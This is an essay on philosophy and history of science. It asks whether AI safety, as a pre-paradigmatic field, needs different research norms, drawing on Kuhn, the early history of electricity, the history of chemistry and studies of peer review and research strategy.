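# Whether Pre-Paradigmatic Fields Such as AI Safety Need Different Research Norms from Mature Sciences

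## Kuhn's distinction and the argument that AI safety needs different norms

In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers share no model of good work and divide into schools that disagree about basic concepts, methods and standards. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), whose examples included optics before Newton and the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin. Members of younger disciplines have since applied the label to themselves, including some people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A central problem in AI safety is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

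Some people who call AI safety pre-paradigmatic infer that it needs different research norms from a mature science. Every field has research norms, which are shared expectations about how to choose, carry out, report or judge research. In a mature science, newcomers learn most of these by working through standard problems, and a chemist doesn't have to explain why chemistry matters before starting lab work. Proponents of different norms argue that AI safety can't work this way because so little in it is settled. They think each researcher needs an explicit model of why their problem matters, meaning a stated chain of reasons that leads from solving the problem to the outcome they want, with every link open to challenge. Whether this follows depends on what a paradigm does for researchers, and Kuhn's account of that supports the argument less than the use of his terms suggests.

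### Paradigms and normal science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn notes how strikingly far the early disagreements in the natural sciences disappear, and he explains this through paradigms. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, a paradigm is a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Lavoisier's chemistry, that was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of work. Students learn their field from these concrete examples, which combine law, theory, application and instruments. Because they learned from the same models, they seldom disagree later about fundamentals. The word "paradigm" soon came to cover both the model solutions and the concepts, methods and standards that a community takes from them.

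Normal science is research inside such a framework. Kuhn described most of it, without contempt, as mopping up. Scientists measure more exactly the facts that the paradigm identifies as revealing, check its predictions where they can, and extend it to cases it had left vague. Often they know roughly what the answer will be and the difficulty is in reaching it, which is why *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a later chapter of the book, compares the work to jigsaws and crosswords. A puzzle has a solution and rules about which solutions count, so someone who scatters jigsaw pieces into a prettier picture has not solved the jigsaw. When a normal project fails to come out near the expected result, colleagues usually blame the scientist rather than the theory. A paradigm therefore also lets scientists learn fairly soon whether a piece of work has succeeded.

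A field without a paradigm has none of this. Writers on optics before Newton shared no body of belief they could take for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and chose observations that suited his own theory. They devoted as much of their writing to arguing against other schools as to discussing light. Kuhn called these writers scientists, though he thought the net result of their work fell short of science. Each school could point to its own progress, but an outsider looking across all of them would have struggled to find any in the field as a whole.

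### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's fullest example is electricity, which in the early eighteenth century meant static electricity. Experimenters rubbed a glass tube, and it attracted chaff or scraps of leaf metal. In 1729 Stephen Gray noticed that the electric power could pass from a rubbed body to other bodies, including some that nobody could electrify by rubbing.

The experimenters, who called themselves electricians, read one another's work but could not agree on which of these effects was basic. Some took attraction and the production of electricity by friction as fundamental, treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying Gray's conduction for as long as they could. A smaller group considered attraction and repulsion equally basic but had no more success explaining conduction. Others began with conduction, described electricity as a fluid that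 runs through bodies, and then had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Kuhn counted almost as many views of the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters. They still disagreed in 1745, when the abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most prominent French electrician of his day, published a theory of two electricities that, according to *Sparks and Lightning*, differed only in the strength and direction of their flow.

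The fluid school discovered the decisive piece of equipment by accident. If electricity is a fluid, one might try to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar. This is a glass vessel with one conductor inside and another outside, and it can store enough charge to give a violent shock. Its behaviour was baffling because it charged well only when the outside was connected to the ground, which made little sense if charging the jar was like filling a bottle.

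In Franklin's explanation, a body is positive when it has more than its normal share of a single electric fluid and negative when it has less. Fluid that the experimenter forces onto the inner surface of the jar cannot cross the glass, but it repels fluid on the outer surface, which drains to the ground. This leaves a surplus inside and an equal deficit outside, and a wire between the two restores the balance in a spark. To reason like this, electricians had to accept that electric fluid acts at a distance, as Newton's gravity does. Kuhn thought this change in what people would accept as an explanation was the key to Franklin's analysis. Earlier workers who saw the effect had attributed it to electrical "atmospheres" or to leaks in the apparatus.

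Franklin's theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it won because it accounted for nearly all the known effects about equally well and no rival did. Afterwards electricians stopped restating first principles and built more specialised instruments. Earlier attempts to measure electrical force with a pan balance had produced no simple regularity. Charles Coulomb found one because he already believed that every particle of the fluid acts on every other at a distance, and he designed his apparatus to measure the force between point charges. A renewed dispute about fundamentals did little harm. Robert Symmer proposed in 1759 that there were two fluids, but electricians concluded that no experiment could distinguish the one-fluid theory from the two-fluid theory, and both camps kept using Franklin's work.

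### Research without a theory

Kuhn wrote that without a paradigm all facts seem equally relevant, so early fact-gathering is "nearly random" compared with what comes later. The historian Friedrich Steinle has given good reasons to think that this poorly describes the electrical experimenters of the 1730s, who worked before Franklin, although readers easily apply it to them.

His main example is Charles Dufay, a member of the Paris Academy of Sciences who also ran the royal botanical garden and could use its collections. For about a year and a half in the 1730s, Dufay experimented on electricity with unusual intensity. Like others before him, he began with one list of materials that become electric when rubbed and another of materials that do not. Earlier workers had reported that warmth and dryness help, so he tried extremes of both, and many materials moved from the second list to the first.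 He eventually concluded that everything solid enough to rub becomes electric, except metals, and that all bodies, with the possible exception of flame, can receive electricity from another body.

Repulsion proved harder, and some of Dufay's contemporaries denied that it existed. He varied how he electrified his bodies, then their size, material, support and distance apart. For a long time he found only the limited rule that an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, charges it on contact and then repels it. Then, while a piece of gold leaf was floating above his charged glass tube, he brought a third electrified body near it. Glass repelled the leaf, as he expected, but copal, a resin, attracted it, which baffled him. After testing more materials, he proposed that there are two electricities, one typical of glass and the other of resin, and that each repels its own kind and attracts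 the other.

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, calls this exploratory experimentation and says it occurs mainly when researchers lack a theory or even adequate concepts. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identified four features of it in Steinle's case studies. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for regularities of the form "if this, then that", revises concepts when the regularities don't emerge, and tries to reduce the set-up to what the effect requires. Testing a hypothesis is different because it requires a stable language in which to state the hypothesis. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, describes a wide range of activity between testing theories and fumbling about with an apparatus.

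There are two reasons for caution about treating this as a refutation of Kuhn. First, Kuhn took his examples of near-random collecting from Pliny's encyclopedia and the natural histories of the seventeenth century, which list the warmth of dung heaps alongside heating by mixture. He credited Dufay's generation with real theories that helped to determine which problems they took up. Second, Dufay did not rely on method alone. In his own report, reprinted in English in *A History of Science*, he wrote that chance had "thrown in my way" the principle of the two electricities. Bycroft, who has studied Dufay's articles, finds that he valued strange effects partly as a means of correcting and confirming hypotheses. This leaves a narrower disagreement about what can give early research direction. Kuhn allowed that it had direction insofar as some theory supplied it, while Steinle shows that a procedure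 can supply it too.

By 1739 a leading Dutch textbook presented the two electricities as a fact learned from experience. Franklin rejected the idea of two fluids but kept the distinction, renaming the two states positive and negative. So electricians agreed on something important several years before they had a paradigm, and that agreement outlasted the theories on either side.

Established sciences also go through periods of exploration. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe the effect, because it did not fit the language of attraction and repulsion. Reports spent half a page on the positions of a battery, a wire and a needle. Within little more than a year, André-Marie Ampère in Paris and Michael Faraday in London had each worked out the basis of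 a new conceptual scheme, and the two schemes were incompatible. Steinle calls such episodes formative periods. If he is right, the norms of exploration apply whenever a science lacks adequate concepts for what it is studying, however old the science is.

### What a paradigm leaves out

None of Dufay's research norms required an account of why electricity mattered. This suggests that we should separate two kinds of foundation for a field, an account of what it studies and a reason to study it. The electricians argued at length about what electricity was. Kuhn discusses the reasons for studying a subject in two passages, both of which bear directly on AI safety.

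In the earlier passage, Kuhn wrote that a paradigm gives a community a criterion for choosing problems. The community chooses problems that it can assume have solutions as long as nobody questions the paradigm, regardless of how important they are. He remarked that really pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution, and he compared them to a jigsaw whose pieces come from two different boxes. He added that a paradigm can even insulate a community from socially important problems that its tools cannot express.

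The other passage comes near the end of the book, where Kuhn asks why normal science moves so fast. Part of his answer is that scientists work for an audience of colleagues and can ignore what the public finds urgent. Unlike engineers, many doctors and most theologians, they don't have to take on urgent problems they lack the tools to solve. He adds that social scientists tend to defend their choice of topic by its social importance, and asks whether one would expect them or natural scientists to solve problems faster.

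On Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field such as chemistry can stop asking what matters because the question plays no part in how their community picks its problems. People who contrast AI safety with mature science usually assume instead that the mature field has already answered the question. If Kuhn is right, a paradigm for AI safety might supply many solvable puzzles without any assurance that solving them makes anyone safer, so a field that exists to prevent a harm has a reason to be wary of that kind of maturity. Its members also have a reason to be wary of choosing problems by urgency alone, since Kuhn thought this makes progress slow.

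Kuhn does support the demand for explicit reasons in one place. Two rival paradigms each solve some problems and leave others unsolved, so people choosing between them have to ask which problems are more important to have solved. Kuhn wrote that this choice has to draw on criteria from outside normal science. Wherever schools compete, then, somebody has to judge what matters by standards that don't belong to any one school.

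### The chemist and the AI safety researcher

The present-day argument for different norms in AI safety grew out of conversations with newcomers on short training fellowships. A chemist can do useful work by learning what the field knows, finding a gap and running experiments on it, without a first-principles account of why chemistry matters. Proponents of the argument hold that an AI safety researcher who tries the same thing cannot tell whether the project matters at all. The steps below include one assumption that the argument needs but its proponents tend to leave unstated.

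1. In a mature science, shared standards pick out open problems and acceptable solutions, so a researcher can contribute without knowing why the field matters.
2. AI safety has no such shared standards, and its basic questions remain open.
3. Its feedback loops are poor: researchers rarely learn, soon enough to change course, whether their work has succeeded.
4. Its purpose is to lower the chance of a catastrophe from AI, and adding to knowledge is only a means to that.
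5. When neither agreement nor feedback can show whether a project serves its purpose, only a chain of reasons from the project to the purpose can.
6. Researchers cannot safely borrow that chain from someone else. (This is the unstated assumption.)
7. Therefore each AI safety researcher needs an explicit model of why their problem matters.

Such a model consists of a threat model and a theory of change. The threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, and the theory of change is an account of how a given result would make that harm less likely.

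The comparison is fair to Kuhn's normal scientist, whose reasons for entering science, such as a wish to be useful, have little to do with her daily work. Its weak point is the step from "someone needs the model" to "each researcher needs it". Proponents grant that people can get by for a while on deference, adopting a conclusion because a trusted person or body holds it, without being able to reconstruct the reasons. They think deference eventually limits people, and that the best researchers are those who have built their own models. That may well be true of the best researchers, but it does not show that everyone else's work is wasted. In most fields, a division of labour lets people without such models do useful work by relying on those who have them.

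The argument does have some support, because the questions of what alignment is and why it matters partly overlap. An account of how a system could come to pursue the wrong goal is both a theory of the subject and a reason to study it. For early researchers of electricity, the two questions were separate. A researcher who cannot say why alignment should be hard lacks motivation and may also be missing part of the problem statement.

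### Whether AI safety is pre-paradigmatic

It is easy to argue that AI safety is pre-paradigmatic, because the field resembles optics before Newton in many ways. Researchers disagree about what would count as having solved alignment, whether we can learn much about more capable systems from experiments on present ones, and whether the main danger lies in the systems or in the people who use them. Some prove theorems about idealised agents, while others study how trained networks compute or test new models for dangerous abilities. These groups have very different standards of evidence, and a good result in one can look irrelevant to another.

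Kuhn himself supplied a reply in a postscript dated 1969 and published in the second edition of 1970, where he withdrew the claim that a field matures when it first acquires a paradigm. He now held that the members of every scientific community share a paradigm, including the competing schools of a field's early period. At maturity the field acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. He also warned against confusing a subject with a community. A paradigm governs a group of practitioners, perhaps a hundred people, while a subject such as heat could exist for a long time without belonging to any single group.

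The correction makes the question "does AI safety have a paradigm?" seem badly posed, because "AI safety" may name a concern that several communities share, as "heat" once named a topic. Each community has its own admired results and its own idea of a good next problem, although people dispute whether, for instance, the study of network internals has a paradigm that produces puzzles yet.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science and one of Kuhn's sharpest critics, questioned the more basic assumption that every subject should imitate the monolithic physics of 1930. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he quoted a social scientist who in 1967 had already placed his own discipline in a "pre-paradigm" stage, with consensus yet to emerge. Feyerabend pointed instead to neurophysiology and parts of psychology, where in his view researchers discussed fundamentals even in their most specific work,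 and he thought this put them ahead of physics. If he was right, arguing about foundations is no sign of immaturity, and the contrast with the untroubled chemist is somewhat weaker.

Still, the argument for different norms does not depend on calling AI safety pre-paradigmatic. It needs only the weaker claim that the communities within AI safety share no standard for ranking each other's problems, which seems true. But this weaker claim supports a weaker conclusion. Researchers already working in one of these communities have colleagues, examples and puzzles to guide them. The lack of a shared standard matters most to people deciding which community to join or fund.

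### Three conditions that can come apart

The argument is persuasive in large part because it conflates three things: a lack of consensus, weak feedback and a practical goal beyond knowledge. AI safety may have all three. Other fields have had only one or two, and each possible combination of one or two has occurred in at least one field.

| Field | No consensus | Weak feedback | Practical goal |
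|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in the 1730s | yes | no | no |
| General relativity before the 1960s | no | yes | no |
| Cancer research | no | no | yes |
| Metaphysics | yes | yes | no |
| Nanotoxicology around 2005 | yes | no | yes |
| Disposal of spent nuclear fuel | no | yes | yes |
| AI safety, as the argument describes it | yes | yes | yes |

The entries are matters of degree, and a specialist could dispute several. They are good enough for asking three questions about a field: what its members agreed on, how they could tell that they were making progress, and who had to know why the work mattered. In the 1730s, electricians agreed on a set of effects and little else. Dufay could tell that he was making progress because he could vary an experiment and see within minutes whether a rule still held. His norms did not require anyone to know what electricity was good for.

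General relativity shows that a scientific community can agree firmly even when it gets very little feedback from nature. When Kuhn was writing, physicists could compare Einstein's theory with nature in three areas at most, and the only long-standing check they still generally accepted was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Yet they did not require each relativist to justify the field.

Curing cancer is as urgent a goal as any, and Kuhn used it as an example of a problem that may not be a puzzle. Yet biologists have broken it into thousands of smaller problems that are puzzles, such as whether a protein drives a tumour's growth or whether a drug blocks that protein. They largely agree on methods. Cell cultures give answers in days, and clinical trials settle questions, though they take years. A biologist can spend a career on one protein because other people do the work that connects it to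 patients. Metaphysicians lack both agreement and experiments, and they spend much of their time defending foundations. But they argue over whether a view is true, and seldom have to show that anything practical depends on it.

Nanotoxicology, the study of harm from particles smaller than about 100 nanometres, comes closer to AI safety because its purpose was practical from the start. As Elliott describes it, toxicologists had long relied on the rule that harm rises with the mass of a dose, and then found that a smaller mass of these particles could do as much damage or more if its total surface area was greater. They did not know which properties mattered. A working group under Gunter Oberdörster responded in 2005 with a plan to measure some fifteen of them, from shape and surface charge to how the material had been stored, and to test the particles on many tissues and in animals. The plan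 used Dufay's method. It gave researchers feedback, though the feedback was far from perfect because many of the assays were still crude. A researcher who measured porosity could rely on the plan to connect her measurements to a hazard.

AI safety researchers also get some quick feedback, since an experiment on a current model may give a clear answer the same afternoon. But the experiment does not show whether the result will reduce the danger from a system that nobody has built yet. The argument for different norms requires only that this second kind of feedback be weak.

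Engineers who plan repositories for spent nuclear fuel are in the same position. They work from settled physics and chemistry, but none of them will live to see whether a repository holds for tens of thousands of years. They therefore write a safety case, a structured argument, open to outside review, for why the site should remain safe. It gives the whole project one explicit model of why each piece of work matters. A chemist who measures how fast a copper canister corrodes contributes one number to the safety case and may be unable to reconstruct the rest. She can defer to it because her colleagues and the regulator accept it as the record of the reasons. AI safety researchers who cannot agree on such a document have to find the reasons elsewhere. The argument for requiring each of them to know all the reasons assumes that no organisation or school could write a safety case good enough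 for its own members to rely on.

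## Chemistry before and after it became a mature science

Chemists now share a periodic table, a set of atomic weights and a system of names. People who argue for different norms in AI safety treat this kind of agreement as normal in a mature science, but chemists took about a century and a half to reach it. During that time they disagreed about what burning is, what counts as an element and how much an atom weighs, yet they still learned a great deal. Their history can therefore be used to check both halves of the comparison, by looking at how people worked before they agreed on foundations and whether their successors can ignore why a problem matters.

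### Alchemy and the affinity table

Some writers compare AI safety to alchemy. Alchemists agreed on their goals, such as turning base metals into gold and prolonging life, but had no dependable way to reach them. These writers hope that whatever turned alchemy into chemistry could do the same for alignment. That hope is hard to act on because there was no single discovery that a younger field could copy. The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe found that until nearly 1700 people used "alchemy" and "chemistry" for the same activity, and that its practitioners weighed their materials and had a working theory of metals. Robert Boyle, whom textbooks often call the first modern chemist, looked for the philosophers' stone.

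The comparison is more useful for thinking about purpose. Alchemists knew why gold mattered, and many had a plan for making it based on a theory of metals. They thought metals consisted of a "mercury" and a "sulphur" in different proportions, so anyone who could adjust the proportions could make gold. But they hid their recipes behind code names, which made it hard for anyone else to find the error in their reasoning.

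Étienne-François Geoffroy, a Paris physician who had trained as an apothecary, gave the Academy of Sciences a table of chemical affinities in 1718 and, in 1722, a paper on the tricks of people who claimed to make gold. Each of the table's sixteen columns has the symbol of a substance at the top and lists below it the substances that combine with it, starting with those that bind most strongly. The column for nitric acid lists iron, copper, lead, mercury and silver. If a chemist has dissolved silver in the acid, adding copper should therefore displace the silver, which falls out as a solid, and adding iron should then displace the copper.

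Geoffroy used a neutral word for the relation, *rapport*, and did not say what caused it. This was prudent because some of his colleagues suspected that talk of attraction would bring Newton's forces into chemistry. Followers of Descartes and followers of Newton could use the same column of his table and check it within minutes. Pharmacists and metalworkers already knew many of the displacements and had their own reasons to care about them.

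The table also gave chemists plenty of experiments to do. Heat sometimes changed the order, so in 1775 the Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman made separate lists for reactions in solution and reactions in fire. He estimated that completing them would take more than 30,000 experiments. This looks a lot like normal science, and Kuhn called affinity theory a paradigm, so chemistry before Lavoisier is an awkward example of a field without one. Around 1800, after chemists had been using such tables for eighty years, Claude-Louis Berthollet showed that the quantities present could also reverse a reaction, so no fixed order could be quite right.

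### Phlogiston and the new names

Meanwhile most chemists had come to explain burning by phlogiston, a component they believed made materials flammable. According to the German physician Georg Ernst Stahl, a material gives off phlogiston when it burns. He thought that a metal heated in air also loses phlogiston and crumbles to a powder called a calx, now called an oxide. In his theory, heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the phlogiston and turns the calx back into metal. The theory connected burning, rusting and smelting. It also explained why metals are so much alike, since they were all thought to contain phlogiston.

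The best-known difficulty for the phlogiston theory was that a metal gets heavier when it turns into calx, although the theory says it loses phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by saying that the metal takes up part of the air, which he named oxygen. In 1787 he and three colleagues, Guyton de Morveau, Berthollet and Fourcroy, published a reformed system of names. Chemists had been using names based on appearance or place, such as oil of vitriol, butter of antimony and Epsom salt. The new names indicated composition. For example, sulphuric acid contains more oxygen than sulphurous acid, and their salts are called sulphates and sulphites. Students learned Lavoisier's theory along with the new vocabulary, which had no convenient word for phlogiston.

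The reformers' system contained errors. "Oxygen" means "acid-former" because Lavoisier thought every acid contained it, but in 1810 Humphry Davy argued correctly that hydrochloric acid contains none. Lavoisier's 1789 list of 33 simple substances included light and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Chemists dropped these errors one at a time and kept the names. Agreeing on how to describe a substance seems to have helped them even where the underlying theory was wrong.

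Agreement may also have held chemistry back. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argued in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists gave up phlogiston too early. He thinks that, on the evidence of the 1780s, each system solved problems that the other couldn't. Lavoisier's dealt better with weights, but it treated metals as elements and so couldn't explain why they resemble one another. Phlogiston theory held that metals are alike because they all contain phlogiston, and the modern explanation, that they all have loosely held electrons, is similar in form. Chang suggests that if chemists had kept working with phlogiston, they might have sooner discovered the links between chemical reactions, electricity and what we now call potential energy. He concludes that a science does better when it keeps several systems going at once.

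Martin Kusch, a philosopher and sociologist of science, replied in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015) that chemists at the time had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier, and objected that Chang reduces a many-sided debate to a contest between two systems. The historian Ursula Klein, in *A Revolution That Never Happened* (2015), doubted that there was much of a rupture to regret. In her account, the two sides worked with the same substances, used the same methods of analysis and shared a concept of chemical compounds that dates to Geoffroy's table.

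Chang's claim that chemistry lost discoveries by abandoning phlogiston can't be tested, so it will remain a conjecture. His narrower point about metals, which Kuhn had also made, is harder to dismiss. Chemists stopped asking a good question because their new theory gave them no way to answer it. Klein's reply matters more for the comparison with AI safety. If she is right, chemists could disagree about phlogiston without much harm because they already agreed on which substances they were working with.

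### HO or H₂O

Lavoisier's victory did not settle the foundations either. In 1808 John Dalton proposed that each element has atoms of a characteristic weight, and for the next fifty years chemists could not agree on the weights. Water shows why. It contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Suppose that a particle of water has *a* atoms of hydrogen and *b* atoms of oxygen, and that an oxygen atom weighs *w* times as much as a hydrogen atom. Then

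*b* × *w* / *a* = 8, so *w* = 8*a* / *b*.

Weighing gives the chemist only one number, which is not enough to determine both the weight of the atom and the ratio of atoms in the formula. For water, Dalton assumed the simplest ratio, one to one, which makes the formula HO and the weight of oxygen 8. If there are two hydrogen atoms to each oxygen, the formula is H₂O and the weight is 16. Hydrogen peroxide, which Louis Jacques Thénard discovered in 1818, did not settle the matter, because it has twice as much oxygen for the same hydrogen and that fits both systems.

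| Weight of oxygen (hydrogen = 1) | Water | Oxygen to hydrogen by mass | Peroxide | Oxygen to hydrogen by mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | HO | 8 : 1 | HO₂ | 16 : 1 |
| 16 | H₂O | 16 : 2, or 8 : 1 | H₂O₂ | 32 : 2, or 16 : 1 |

The volumes of reacting gases offered a way to settle the formula of water. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to make two volumes of steam. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, hold equal numbers of molecules. One oxygen molecule must then supply two molecules of water, so it must contain at least two atoms. Dalton rejected this, and so did Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the most influential chemist of the next generation. Berzelius held that atoms combine because they carry opposite charges, so two identical atoms should not bond. He still wrote water with two hydrogens, on other grounds. Many chemists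 preferred to keep 8 as oxygen's weight relative to hydrogen, because they could measure that combining weight without guessing about atoms.

By the 1850s, chemists in different laboratories used the same symbols to mean different things. August Kekulé's textbook of 1861 listed nineteen formulas that chemists had proposed for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Chemists still made progress despite this disagreement. Justus Liebig's apparatus of 1831 let students measure the carbon in an organic compound by burning it, and a chemist who wrote water as HO got the same percentage as one who wrote it as H₂O. William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, when chemists still disagreed about the formula for water.

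Kekulé and two colleagues called an international congress at Karlsruhe in September 1860 to address disagreements over atomic weights. About 140 chemists met for three days but did not impose a single set of weights. At the end, a colleague of the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro handed out a pamphlet that Cannizzaro had written for his students. It turned Avogadro's proposal into a procedure. The chemist weighs equal volumes of many gases and vapours, sets the hydrogen molecule at 2, and uses the densities to find the weights of the other molecules. The chemist then works out how much of each molecule's weight is oxygen. Water weighs 18, of which 16 is oxygen. Carbon monoxide weighs 28, with 16 of oxygen, and carbon dioxide weighs 44, with 32. No oxygen compound has less than 16, and every amount is a multiple of 16, which suggests that the oxygen atom weighs 16. If it weighed 8, some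 molecule ought to contain 8 or 24.

Lothar Meyer read Stanislao Cannizzaro's pamphlet on atomic weights, which was distributed at the 1860 Karlsruhe congress, and later wrote that it had cleared away his doubts. Dmitri Mendeleev, who also attended the congress, used the new weights for the periodic table he published in 1869. In France, Marcellin Berthelot resisted them for decades. The central idea, Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules, was almost fifty years old by the time of the congress, so lack of data doesn't fully explain the delay. Chemists had to see that the hypothesis gave consistent answers across many compounds, and they had to explain the vapours that seemed to violate it, some of which were found to decompose when heated.

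From Geoffroy to Karlsruhe, chemists agreed on substances, operations and, increasingly, weights. They could tell they were making progress because they could see whether one substance displaced another, and because chemists they didn't know got the same results from their analyses. Customers in medicine, mining and dyeing supplied many of the reasons for the work, but the results were just as usable whether or not a chemist shared those reasons.

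### Whether chemists ask what matters

Chemistry after 1860 fits the argument's picture of a mature science much better. Kuhn wrote that nobody in such a science spends years on a better spectrometer "simply because of the importance of the information". Even so, chemists might do better work if they thought about importance more.

The mathematician Richard Hamming began eating lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratories, and asked them what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were doing their work if it was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him. That autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that he had spent the summer thinking about what Hamming had asked. McCall hadn't changed his research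 but was glad to have thought about it.

Hamming liked to add that McCall soon became head of his department, while Hamming never heard of the others again. People who recruit for alignment research retell the story, as *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* does, to show that a researcher needs to know the field's main obstacles. The story is weak evidence because it is one man's recollection of a lunch table, and he picked out the success afterwards. McCall's decision to keep the same research also weakens the lesson, because after a summer of reflection he returned to the problems that his training and employer had already given him.

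Hamming said that time travel and antigravity were not important problems, however much they would change the world, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. This view of importance is close to Kuhn's point about puzzles. It also limits where Hamming's question applies. A commenter on *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of exercises for alignment researchers, conceded that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite suit pre-paradigmatic fields.

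Larger studies have looked at how chemists use their freedom to choose. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015) used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the American index of biomedical literature. Each abstract came with a list of the chemicals in the article, and the team linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same list. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and nearly 85 million links. The team then sorted the links that articles contributed between 1983 and 2008 by whether they repeated a known pair, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or brought in a chemical that was new to the network.

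Repeated links made up 85.8 per cent, new links between known chemicals 12.4 per cent, and links to new chemicals 1.8 per cent. These shares barely changed in twenty-five years, although the number of untried pairs of chemicals for every known pair rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues grant that most untried pairs may be worthless, but still conclude that scientists were failing to take full advantage of the new possibilities.

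Over three years, articles that only repeated known links collected 8.38 citations on average, against 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. Winners of 137 prizes also introduced new chemicals more often than other authors did. But to match a safe project in expected citations, a project on a new link would have to succeed at least 76 per cent as often (8.38 divided by 11.00). For a new chemical the figure is 65 per cent. The team thought the real odds were probably worse, which would make caution the sensible career choice, but they could not check because failed projects leave no abstracts.

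The 85.8 per cent is a share of links, so articles that mention more chemicals have more weight. An article that mentions ten contributes 45 links, while one that mentions two contributes only one. A repeated link also need not be a repeated experiment. Someone who discovers how a familiar drug acts on a familiar protein has learned something new, but the study still counts the link as a repeat. The study does show that chemists mostly work close to what they know, but judging whether they stay too close requires some idea of what a better strategy would look like.

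*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) models science as a series of experiments that gradually uncovers a hidden network of relationships between molecules, and measures a strategy by how many experiments it needs to do so. The team compared thousands of strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Staying near central, well-studied molecules works well in a young field, where most experiments find something. As the field matures and the easy links run out, efficient strategies involve more risk and more distant combinations. Real researchers had instead become more conservative. The team also found that discovery would speed up if more scientists published their failures.

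On this evidence, researchers most need someone to ask whether the next problem is worth doing when their field is mature, and habit seems to be a worse guide then than it was at the start. But the result doesn't support telling a pre-paradigmatic field to stay cautious. A young field in the model is one with few known links, where everyone already agrees on what a molecule is and what counts as finding a link. Chemists before Karlsruhe lacked that agreement. Rzhetsky and colleagues also measure how fast scientists uncover the network, so a link that leads to a medicine counts the same as one that leads nowhere.

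### How far chemists agree

Perhaps chemists can let their community decide which problems matter most. That depends on whether the community has a shared ranking, and the evidence on this seems at first to conflict.

In 1972 Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon published a survey of university scientists in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. According to Pfeffer's *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993), they asked respondents to rank seven fields by how much their members agreed on laws, theories and methods. Respondents gave similar rankings, with physics and chemistry at the top. Social scientists also reported less agreement than physical scientists about what to teach and what a degree should require. Pfeffer notes that such a survey may measure a field's reputation for consensus, but he cites less subjective evidence that points the same way. Departments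 in high-consensus fields can build longer chains of prerequisite courses. Journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60 per cent or more of submissions, compared with 20 per cent or less in sociology, psychology and political science.

Nine years later, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon tested how much reviewers agree on new work. They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, 50 each from chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics, half of which had won funding, and had new reviewers rate them all (Harnad, 1985, *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*). The new ratings would have reversed a quarter of the decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed half, so the three concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on its merits and its author and half on the luck of who reviews it.

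Harnad thought this overdramatic. The "reversals" only restate the correlation between the old average ratings and the new ones, which was 0.60 in chemical dynamics and a respectable 0.66 in economics. Each average came from about four reviewers, and more reviewers would have raised the correlation. Carole Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, gives the reliability of a single reviewer, roughly the correlation between two people who rate the same proposal, as 0.25 in chemical dynamics, 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters, each with reliability *r*, is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For four chemists it gives 0.57, close to the observed 0.60. To reach 0.80, a common standard for psychological tests, the foundation would need twelve chemists for each proposal.

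The luck comes partly from small panels, but any two chemists really did disagree, at least as much as two economists did. Low reliability can arise when all the proposals are competent, which leaves reviewers little to agree about, and chemists may well have weeded out the hopeless ideas before anyone wrote them up. Lee adds that reviewers who all value novelty can reasonably differ over the respects in which a project should be novel. Under either explanation, chemists still can't rely on the ranking.

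Cole's *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* probably reconciles the two sets of results correctly. Consensus is low at the research frontier of every discipline, and it isn't significantly lower in the social sciences. Lodahl and Gordon had asked mostly about settled knowledge, the part taught in courses. Chemists firmly agree on what water is and how to show that a reaction has worked, but they agree much less on which reaction to study next.

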